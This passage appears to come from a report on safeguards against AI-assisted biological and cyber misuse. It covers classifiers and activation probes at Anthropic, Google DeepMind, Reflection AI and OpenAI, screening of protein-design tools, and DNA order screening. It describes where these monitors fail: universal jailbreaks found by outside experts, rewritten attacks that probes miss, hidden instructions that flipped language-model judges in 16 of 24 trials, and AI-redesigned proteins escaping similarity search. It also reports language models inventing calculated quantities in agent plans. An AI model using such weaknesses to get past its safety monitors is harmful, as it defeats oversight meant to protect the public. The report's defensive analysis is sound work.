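| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

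The fall in computing overhead is large enough to be convincing. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final system if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is measured from the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. The table gives 0.073% for what looks like the same design because that figure comes from Anthropic's later implementation of it. From 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the text cascade did. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals of harmless requests in return for an eightfold cut in cost, unless the difference is due to the traffic, which came from different periods.

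The vulnerability counts are weak evidence of which system is more robust. At the first design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. At the text cascade's rate, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The final system may well be more robust than the original, but finding one vulnerability is no evidence that it is more robust than the cascade. Real attempts aren't independent, because a tester may spend thousands of them refining one idea, which makes the counts even less informative.

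Conditions also changed between rounds. The first design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, began giving testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. These changes should have made the testers more effective, which counts in favour of the later systems, but the size of the effect is unknown.

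None of the paid testers got the text cascade to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Universal jailbreaks could also exist for the final system. Its testers found none in an estimated 1,736 hours, which gives some indication of the effort an attacker needs but doesn't show that none exist.

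Automated attacks have since become stronger than the human attacks in these bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that the company built to find jailbreaks and compared with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests, and within 48 hours. The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses before release, but its success also makes a clean result from a few hundred human testers less reassuring than it was in January.

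### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind uses activation probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, done on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It covers only probes on the prompt and leaves the model's answers for future work. But these probes need the activations the main model produces as it processes the prompt, so they work the same way as Anthropic's and face many of the same problems.

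Very long prompts were among the hardest to screen. A programmer may paste several whole codebases into a prompt, and some of the test prompts ran to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average. Another design, which learned to weight some tokens more than others, still missed 88%. Using only the highest-scoring token caught all of these attacks, but one version of this approach also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

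The design that the researchers selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result:

score = maxᵢ ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ), with j running from i − 9 to i

The probe uses the activations to calculate vⱼ, the evidence of harm at token j, and αⱼ, that token's weight in the average. This version, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

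Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges only those in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check. One cascade that combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

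The researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to almost never interrupt harmless users. A probe can therefore get a good overall score and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look natural, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 21%. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe did better, missing 2.4% to Flash's 8.7%. These results are mixed evidence on whether probes are harder to fool, and the researchers concede that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

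### Finding the harmful part of a long session

AI agents make the timing problem harder because a session may contain dozens of requests, tool calls and explanations, with the harmful part somewhere in the middle. A developer wants the filter to flag that part without flagging anything else, including the model's refusals.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this at Reflection AI. They split more than 50,000 training sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk separately. They kept a version of Anthropic's weighted loss but applied it within each chunk. Their probe is recurrent, meaning it keeps a running summary of the session and updates it at each token. It reads a single layer of Reflection's Beam model and has only about 350,000 trainable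 parameters.

Labelling each chunk instead of each session made probes much better at picking out harmful requests. The researchers scored detection at low false-positive rates on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one matched pair, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90, and the same design trained on one label per session scored 0.64. The session-trained probe was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm at all. A developer who wants to stop an answer partway needs the finer labels, but one who only wants to know which sessions to review afterwards may not.

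With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. This somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Kimi K3 also had only one call per chunk and no special training for the task. On whole sessions the two nearly tied, at 94.1% and 92.6%. On short, isolated requests, all three language models in the study did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe is most useful for locating harm within long sessions, which it does with a small fraction of the computation.

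The probe also flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. When the researchers replayed successful attacks recorded by an outside testing company, the estimated share of attacks that succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Still, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test against it would probably do better.

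A flag can also come too late. If the answer streams to the user as it is generated, a flag near the end prevents very little. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe first raised an alert before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and after it in 795, and it missed the other 168. In the replayed attacks, the researchers counted a flag at any point up to the end of the answer as a block. Anthropic's researchers counted the same way in their tests on recorded jailbreaks, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

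### How OpenAI pauses the stream

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra address this by holding back text that the user hasn't yet received. In higher-risk uses, activation probes (OpenAI calls them activation classifiers) run while the model writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a second check decides whether the content is harmful. If so, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the stream resumes, so a false alarm from the probes gives a harmless user a pause instead of a refusal. OpenAI first used this design with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. It has to retrain the probes for each model because activation patterns differ.

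The pause still depends on an alert, so it cannot withhold harmful text that appears on the user's screen before the probe's score rises.

A second system covers all conversations and has two tiers. The first consists of fast topical classifiers, some based on activations, which check only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the conversation, it goes to the second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety rules. This safety reasoner determines which category, if any, of OpenAI's threat list the answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. It is also the second check for conversations that the activation probes flag.

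OpenAI's first tier therefore serves a different purpose from Anthropic's. Anthropic trains its probe to detect harm, so most biology questions should pass unflagged. OpenAI's classifiers detect topics, so they should flag a student's homework on viruses as readily as a request for a weapon, leaving the reasoner to distinguish between them. This makes the first tier's task easier and sends more cases to the more capable model, but it also means running compute-intensive checks more often on everyone who works in biology or security. An attacker can still try to disguise a request as another subject, which may be one reason OpenAI uses several first-tier classifiers and escalates whenever any of them fires.

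The system also blocks some dual-use help that the model's training might allow, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments or developing chains of software exploits outside the verified access programme. A user may therefore see Astra begin a helpful answer and then stop.

OpenAI had four private testing firms attack these safeguards and told them at which stage each attempt failed, which ordinary users aren't told. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has since mitigated them. Those searches had access to the model's written-out reasoning and the internal safety policies, so an outsider would have had more difficulty finding the same weaknesses.

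SecureBio's test, described earlier, was an outside check of all the safeguards together. Astra refused 82.9% of the marked requests, counting both outright blocks and "soft" refusals, where a panel of models judged that the answer didn't really address the question. Part of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol probably comes from better refusal training. In OpenAI's tests without the filters, the share of dual-use biology requests handled safely rose from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra.

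OpenAI's 97.0% and SecureBio's 82.9% don't contradict each other, because they come from different sets of requests and the two organisations may well disagree about which dual-use questions a model should answer. The remaining 17.1% of SecureBio's requests also didn't all produce dangerous help. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that answers that don't count as refusals can differ substantially in how risky they are.

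## Screening AI tools that design proteins and DNA

Biological design tools, like chatbots, could help someone make a biological weapon. These AI models output proteins, stretches of DNA or other biological designs. A typical one takes a sequence or a structure as input and returns a new one. A filter trained on conversation gets almost no useful information from this exchange, because the user states no purpose and the output contains no words. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a different policy response.

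A protein can be written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. Its function depends largely on the shape the chain folds into and on the molecules and cells it interacts with in the body. Two proteins with different letters can do the same job, and changing a single letter can stop a protein from working. According to *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025), whether a protein is harmful depends on its shape, the cells around it, what it attaches to and how the immune system reacts, and even the most advanced models can't predict most of this from the letters alone.

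Even knowing what a design does may not show whether someone will misuse it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers need those predictions, but someone else could use them to help design a more harmful variant.

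*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. That is a reason for tool developers to leave screening to the companies that sell DNA. But those companies mainly compare orders with known sequences, and a Microsoft-led team has shown that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins can escape that comparison. A check inside the design tool can use information that a DNA order lacks. It can examine the target the user enters, the finished design, or the whole plan if an AI agent is doing the work.

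### Checking the target

Many protein-design tools design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, usually another protein. The user enters the target and the tool returns candidate binders. NTI has developed a screen that checks the target before the tool designs anything. Yassif, Teran and Palmer describe it in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* as a proof of concept for tools that design binders to proteins important for human health.

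The screen uses a protein language model, which learns from millions of protein sequences, typically by predicting letters that its developers have masked. The model turns each protein into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from its internal states. The smallest model in the widely used ESM-2 family produces 320 numbers per protein. Proteins with similar shapes or functions tend to have similar embeddings, even if their letters differ a good deal. One common way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

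cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A screen using this measure would compare the user's target with every protein on a list of sensitive targets and flag the request if the highest result reached a threshold.

A target is easier to judge than a design because the target is usually a natural protein that biologists have already studied. Experts can decide in advance which targets are sensitive, so the screen only has to recognise them or their close relatives. The design may resemble nothing in nature, and nobody has tested it yet.

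The drawback is that the target shows only what the new protein should attach to, and binding to the same target may treat a disease in one case and cause harm in another. The human proteins that an attacker would most like to disrupt are also likely to interest drug developers, so most flags would probably fall on legitimate research. A flag is therefore a better reason to check who the user is than to refuse the request, and Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the screen with trusted-access programmes.

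They call it a "very early version" and say that both the method and the list of targets need more work. Their announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot estimate how many sensitive targets it would miss or how many drug projects it would interrupt. It also covers only one kind of tool. It could not screen a model that predicts how mutations change a virus, for example, because such a model has no binding target to check.

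### Checking the finished design

Screening the output works for more tools, because every design tool produces a design. Chan and colleagues recommend screening generated sequences for hazardous function as well as for similarity to known threats. Screening for function requires a classifier that can detect dangerous functions in sequences it wasn't trained on.

Natural proteins come in families with closely related sequences. If members of one family appear in both the training data and the test data, such a classifier can do well just by remembering the family. *SafeBench-Seq* (2025) therefore groups related proteins and puts each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. It provides an open baseline classifier, trained on public data, that runs on an ordinary processor, so a small laboratory could afford to use it.

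BioFirewall, an open-source screen for software that plans changes to the human genome, has more detailed results. Its developers at Vellore Institute of Technology in India tested it on 482 safer stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless proteins (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, *BioFirewall*, 2026). The classifier calculated a weighted sum of the values in each protein's ESM-2 embedding, much like the linear probes that Anthropic uses on its own models. At a threshold that flagged four of the harmless proteins, or 1.1%, it caught 72% of the stand-ins. A search for similar sequences caught 20.7%.

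That looks like a large improvement, but there are two reasons for caution. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from 43% to 89%, and a much cruder classifier, which used only the proportions of the different amino acids and not their order, caught 56.2% at the same threshold. A version of the embedding-based classifier trained so that it could not rely on those proportions caught 53.9%. This version still ranked the proteins better than the crude classifier across all thresholds, so the embeddings contain some information about function. It is still unclear how much that information helps at a threshold strict enough for practical use.

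The released software also does not include this classifier. It uses a simpler method based on a smaller ESM-2 model, with reference data from 15 toxin stand-ins and 16 harmless proteins. The 72% detection rate is therefore evidence of what such a screen could do, but it does not measure how well the released version works.

Even a 1.1% false-positive rate may be too high for a design tool, because users generate many candidates at a time. If errors were independent, a researcher who generated 50 harmless designs would have about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. But candidates for the same target resemble one another, so some projects would probably get many false alarms and most would get none.

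The researchers also asked general-purpose language models to judge 200 of the proteins, made up of 100 stand-ins and 100 harmless proteins. The specialised classifier caught 63% of the stand-ins in this smaller set with a 1% false-positive rate. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 caught between 1% and 5% of those they judged. DeepSeek's model caught 78% but flagged 18% of the harmless proteins it judged. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on only 29 of the stand-ins and 82 of the harmless proteins. If every missing verdict counted as an alarm, Opus would have caught 82% of the stand-ins and flagged 18% of the harmless proteins.

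None of these models was trained specifically for this task, and each judged every protein only once. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a language model that screens conversations well can also screen raw sequences.

### Checking the agent's plan

BioFirewall is meant mainly to check plans. An AI agent that designs a change to the human genome has to choose an enzyme, the DNA to insert, where to insert it and how to deliver it. A DNA supplier receives only the sequence to make, so it can't tell where in the genome the customer will insert it. Where DNA is inserted can affect a patient's safety. In early gene-therapy trials for a severe immune disorder, some patients developed leukaemia after the inserted DNA switched on a nearby gene called LMO2.

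The software scores a plan on five points: the inserted DNA, its location, the type of edit, whether the change is heritable and how much of the genome it affects. It then allows the plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. A separate monitor looks for harmful work split across several plans, and it caught the kinds of split that its developers built it to detect.

Most of these hazards concern patients and their descendants rather than weapons, and Ali and colleagues leave the screening of pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers. BioFirewall is therefore a narrow defence against biological weapons. It is mainly useful as a working example of checking an agent's plan before the agent can carry it out.

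BioFirewall checks only the structured fields of the plan and discards any text around them, so an attacker can't change its verdict by adding instructions to that text. In a comparison, the researchers hid instructions in the material given to two open-weight language models acting as judges. The models changed from refusing or flagging a plan to allowing it in 16 of 24 trials. BioFirewall's verdict never changed, as its design guarantees. But another program has to turn the user's request into those fields, and the tests did not cover that step. If the fields describe the work incorrectly, BioFirewall will screen the incorrect description.

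To find out how often the software would obstruct honest researchers, the developers ran 288 legitimate plans through it, and it refused none. If each plan had an independent probability p of refusal, the chance of no refusals in n plans would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 288, the bound is about 1%. But 280 of the plans were copies of one template with a different gene name filled in, and the other eight came from two more templates. Counting templates instead of plans gives n = 3 and a bound of 63%. The paper gives both figures, and the second is a more realistic guide to what the test can establish. The test also counted only refusals, but flags can delay work too, because the software holds a flagged plan if the user is unverified.

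The location check does only slightly better than chance. The researchers tested it on genes that cause tumours in mice when DNA lands in them, excluding genes already on the check's own list of cancer genes. It scored 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be enough to justify sending a plan to a human reviewer, but it is far too low to justify refusing one automatically.

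The same team also built PEN-STACK, a set of 22 tools that AI agents can call when they plan genome changes, mainly to stop the agents from making up numbers. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three language models for 240 quantities that have to be calculated, such as the expected number of unintended edits. Without tools or a warning against guessing, the models invented at least 97% of them. With the tools, they invented none, although the smallest model completed only 27% of the calculations. This helps screening because checking a plan is of little use if the agent has made up its contents.

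PEN-STACK's own biosecurity screen gave the expected verdict on all eight test designs. The developers wrote the expected verdicts themselves, and they describe the result as a self-consistency check with unmeasured error rates. The test shows that the software follows its own rules, but not that the rules separate dangerous designs from safe ones. Even if outside experts had labelled the eight designs, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31% by the formula above. BioFirewall reuses PEN-STACK's safety code, so the two systems aren't independent evidence.

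### Telling the DNA supplier where a design came from

A tool's developer and a DNA supplier each have part of the information needed to judge an unfamiliar design. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* describes the current response to orders that resemble nothing in nature as a patchwork of case-by-case decisions. The supplier can question the customer but has no reliable record of how the design was made.

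NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposed that design tools record metadata while they work and sign it cryptographically. An NTI white paper (2025) developed this into a Biodesign Metadata Exchange, which would send a design's origin, editing history and intended use along with the DNA order. NTI and the company Lattice Automation are now developing a standard for the exchange, and they planned to test the idea with tool developers and DNA suppliers.

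In outline, the tool creates a digital signature by running the design and its record through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signing the fingerprint with a secret key. The supplier recalculates the fingerprint from the files it receives and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even a single letter of the design or the record, the check fails.

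BioFirewall contains a simple version of this, called a design passport. It ties the screen's result to a fingerprint of the plan, and the software can refuse to send anything for synthesis without a valid passport. The released version signs and checks passports with the same key, which it stores in the same running program as the screen, so someone who controls that computer could forge a passport. The researchers acknowledge this and say a real deployment would need a separate signing service and outside parties who can check signatures but not create them.

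A valid signature proves where a record came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the user told the truth about the intended use. An attacker can also order DNA without any record, and a supplier can't treat a missing record as suspicious while most honest customers have none to send. For now, signed metadata would mainly help legitimate customers get unusual orders approved.

Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio puts a mark of origin into the protein itself. It chooses some of the amino acids so that they form a pattern, which a supplier with the right key can detect. The mark stays with the sequence even if someone discards the accompanying files. Changing amino acids could damage the protein, but *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that watermarked binders matched unwatermarked ones in laboratory tests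 on three targets.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests using watermarks in tools that already have other safeguards. A supplier who finds a watermark could then infer that the design has probably passed some checks, though the watermark itself doesn't make the design safe. Very few tools currently have such safeguards.

### How many tools have safeguards

In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. Large language models such as Claude and GPT raise that share, because 95% of those in the survey have safeguards. Among the other biological models, the share is 1.4%.

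The survey's percentages imply that only about 17 of these specialised models had any safeguard, and that one of them filtered requests or designs while running. The rest relied mostly on additional training or on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. An earlier count, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, so there is little sign of rapid improvement.

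These numbers are probably a slight undercount. Language models extracted most of the data from published papers, and Epoch AI's staff checked every tool reported to have safeguards but only a few of those reported to have none. The survey also covers few of the tools that drug companies use in house. The newest language models it names, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now several versions old. Even with these gaps filled, the 1.4% share would probably remain small.

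Much of the gap comes from how researchers release these tools. Universities produce most of the publicly documented ones. A research group typically publishes a paper and often the code, and users run the model on their own computers, so the group has no requests to screen and no accounts to close. In the survey, 58% of models came with open code for running them, and only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface that the developer controls. Users can often remove a filter that comes with the files, as with other open-weight models.

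Leaving dangerous data out of training avoids that problem, and developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing a model openly, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) by training ESM-2 models without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect was larger in bigger models. However, further training on the missing viral families restored the lost performance for about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Filtering therefore provides some protection against a person who lacks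 the data or the skill, but very little against a competent laboratory.

Enforcement is much easier when the developer hosts the tool and controls who can use it, which is why NTI treats managed access as the foundation for oversight. But managed access makes some research harder, because many researchers build on one another's models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey were modified versions of an earlier one, most often ESM-2, and modifying a model usually requires its files.

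### When a general model does the designing

Some protein design is now moving to general-purpose models that already have filters. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that researchers can give general directions to programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which then write and run the code that operates the biological design tools.

Such an agent can run a design project with little human help. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a written protocol for designing binders and had them run 24- to 48-hour projects on 16 targets. The protocol contained no design for any particular target, and no human took part in the design decisions. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model did very well at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools.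 OpenAI had switched off the model's biological filters for that test.

With the filters on, a developer can screen this work in ways that the maker of a standalone tool can't, because the developer has access to the whole conversation. If the user has already explained the purpose, a filter doesn't have to infer it from an amino acid sequence. Claude Fable's filter already reroutes many molecular-design requests, and NTI found that some companies' policies were slowing public access to agents that use biological tools.

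The same abilities also make those filters more important. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced models may increasingly be able to imitate restricted biological tools using published papers and open software, or help users restore abilities that a tool's developer had removed. A safeguard on a specialised tool could then depend on whether a chatbot refuses to help someone rebuild the tool without that safeguard. But a chatbot's filters would not screen someone with enough expertise to run an open design tool without an agent.

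## Screening DNA orders before the molecule is made

Someone who designs a protein without going through any AI filter still has to get the DNA made, and a supplier can check the order first. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best place to stop someone from engineering a pandemic pathogen. Its writers aren't neutral, because they work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects. But they had assessed more than 200 other places for controls, and part of their reasoning is hard to dispute. Unlike an order for pipettes, which reveals almost nothing about the buyer's purpose, an order for DNA specifies exactly what the buyer wants to make.

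### What happens to an order

To check the customer, a reviewer may look up publications and affiliations, search sanctions lists and consider whether the stated purpose is plausible. Much of this work is still manual.

If the screening software finds no match with a known sequence of concern and the customer's details are in order, production can go ahead. If it finds a match, a human reviewer examines the order and usually has days to do so.

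A match doesn't show that the customer is planning harm, because much of this work is dual use and dangerous bacteria also have many ordinary genes. Under the 2024 US rules, suppliers could exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). For other matches, the reviewer can ask about the project or request a further signed statement from the customer.

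The supplier then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. If it refuses without reporting, the customer can try another supplier, which won't know about the first attempt.

### How the software finds a match

Screening software looks for stretches that the order shares with a known sequence. One simple measure splits each protein into overlapping runs of five amino acids and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

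J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top line counts the runs that both proteins contain, and the bottom line counts the different runs in either. If each protein has 100 different runs and they share 60, the similarity is 60/140, or about 43%. BLAST, the best-known search program, also allows for small differences and gaps. It finds short matches, extends them in both directions and scores the result.

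Suppliers screen both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Three DNA letters specify one amino acid, and different triplets can specify the same one, so two quite different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that comparing proteins can reveal similarities that remain after the DNA letters have changed.

Screening software doesn't always flag an order with a high similarity score, because harmless organisms often have genes closely related to those in dangerous ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to search a broad database and flag the order only if its best match is a known sequence of concern. The software can still flag a harmless gene because it comes from a regulated organism.

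IFP points to free similarity-search tools that screen thousands of DNA letters per second, some of which a supplier can run on its own computers. The main weakness of similarity search is that it can only detect sequences that resemble an entry in the database.

### What an order reveals and what it doesn't

A chatbot user can describe a project vaguely or dishonestly, but a DNA supplier needs the exact sequence to make the molecule. The supplier also has the buyer's name, a payment and a delivery address. An AI filter may have none of this information. An address is also more useful to police than an anonymous chat account.

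Synthesis screening also covers people who never used AI. In 2009, well before chatbots became a biosecurity concern, suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders.

But the supplier can't see any conversation with an AI model that led to an order, and usually can't tell what the customer has bought from other suppliers. Some groups have begun work on a shared clearinghouse that would let suppliers compare orders, but IFP says much work remains.

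Some routes to a biological weapon don't require ordering DNA. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to build its genome, and IFP considers live pathogens comparably important to control. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* raises a different problem. Someone could in theory build something harmful without using any pathogen's sequence, and a database of known pathogens would be little help against that.

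### The Microsoft-led test of AI-redesigned proteins

A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that AI-redesigned proteins can escape this kind of comparison. The researchers used protein-design tools to create versions of natural toxins and viral proteins that had very different amino acid sequences but should still fold into a similar shape. They then ran the new sequences through the screening tools that suppliers use.

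The experiment took place entirely on computers. To estimate which designs might still work, the researchers compared each one's predicted shape with the original's and considered how confident the prediction was. A similar shape makes a similar function more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody made the redesigned dangerous proteins to test them. The study therefore showed that the screening software could miss redesigned proteins, but left open whether anyone could exploit this to obtain a working toxin.

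The team showed that updating the tools made them better at catching the redesigned proteins. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether redesigned versions still work. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that design tools may not yet be able to produce proteins that both keep working and look different enough to escape the updated software. This is reassuring, although IFP notes that the laboratory test covered only a few proteins and that the design tools in the *Science* study date from around 2023.

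Wittmann and colleagues then tested whether the updated tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments, which contain less information. They used 5,505 sequences that were dangerous in theory and 1,036 harmless ones. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

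The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flags as harmful, and FN is the number of harmful sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. On some of the shorter fragments, the four tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. If a test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences and a tool made both kinds of error equally often, 0.8 would mean an error rate of 10% and 0.5 would mean 25%, so a supplier's choice of software can matter a good deal.

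These scores probably overstate the tools' performance somewhat. The researchers included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of fragment size, but it excluded the designs that were hardest to detect.

Wittmann and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the updated tools work against widely used design software, but they expect similarity search to become less effective as that software improves. By November, Sentinel Bio was more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warned that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further updates. The two statements are compatible, because a tool that works against existing design software may fail against later versions. Suppliers clearly can't rely on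 a single update.

### Asking what a protein does

One proposed solution is to screen orders for function as well as similarity. Abel and colleagues argue that a supplier only has to determine whether it can rule out that a protein performs one particular harmful function, which is a much narrower task than predicting everything the protein does.

There is good reason to think software can learn to answer this. To work, a protein has to fold properly and place the right chemical groups in the right positions, and very few sequences produce a protein that does both. Even for a simple binding function, fewer than one in 100 billion sequences may work. The sequences that work should therefore share features, including some that similarity search misses.

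Abel and colleagues suggest starting with protein toxins, because scientists have studied them for decades and understand fairly well how their structure causes harm. Each small classifier would cover one toxic function. It would label a sequence as probably having the function, confidently ruled out, or uncertain, and a person would review every sequence it didn't rule out. Proteins that help viruses enter cells could follow. Functions that depend on the whole organism, such as evading the immune system, would come later.

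False positives could become a problem as the number of classifiers grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier runs 50 classifiers, each of which wrongly flags one harmless sequence in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless sequence is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A large supplier would then need people to review about one harmless sequence in 20. More general models might avoid this, but nobody knows how well they would work on proteins unlike those in their training data. In July, Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no screen based on predicting function was ready for routine use, although Abel and colleagues note that some existing tools already include elements of this approach.

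### CRC-Screen's measured errors

*CRC-Screen*, published in May 2026, tests a screening method on toxins from unfamiliar groups of animals. The method combines three scores for each protein. The first is the five-letter overlap described above. For the second, five large language models read a description of the protein and estimate how hazardous it is, and the system drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other three. The third uses text embeddings to measure how similar the description is to descriptions of known toxins.

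The system then sets its threshold with a method called conformal risk control. It tries different thresholds on a set of n known hazards, counts the number m that each would miss, and picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the miss rate the supplier is willing to accept. The extra 1 on top allows for the possibility that the next hazard will be a miss. With 55 hazards and α at 5%, the system can accept one miss, because 2/56 is 3.6%, but not two, because 3/56 is 5.4%. With so few hazards, no threshold can guarantee a rate below about 1.8%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take at least 999.

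The test used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database. In each of ten rounds, the system had to recognise toxins from a family it had not been trained on, such as pit vipers, scorpions or cone snails. It missed none of them, and its only false alarm was one of the 20 harmless proteins in the sea anemone round. With the overlap score alone, it had to flag every harmless protein to keep the miss rate down.

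The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It holds only if new toxins are like those used to set the threshold, and the test deliberately used toxins from different families. After correcting for that difference, *CRC-Screen* guarantees only that the expected miss rate is below 24% for pit vipers and 49% for wolf spiders, with the limits for the other families in between. The observed miss rates of zero also come from small samples. Some rounds had only five toxins, and by the formula used earlier for BioFirewall's refusals, no misses in five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

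A bigger problem with applying the result to real orders is that two of the three scores come from the protein's database description, which gives its name, organism and function. The same database also supplied the labels that defined which proteins were toxins, so the description of a known snake toxin may already identify it as one. A newly AI-designed protein has no such entry, and a dishonest customer could write a misleading one. *CRC-Screen* is therefore good evidence that language models can recognise toxins from written descriptions, but weak evidence that they could recognise an undescribed toxin from an order.

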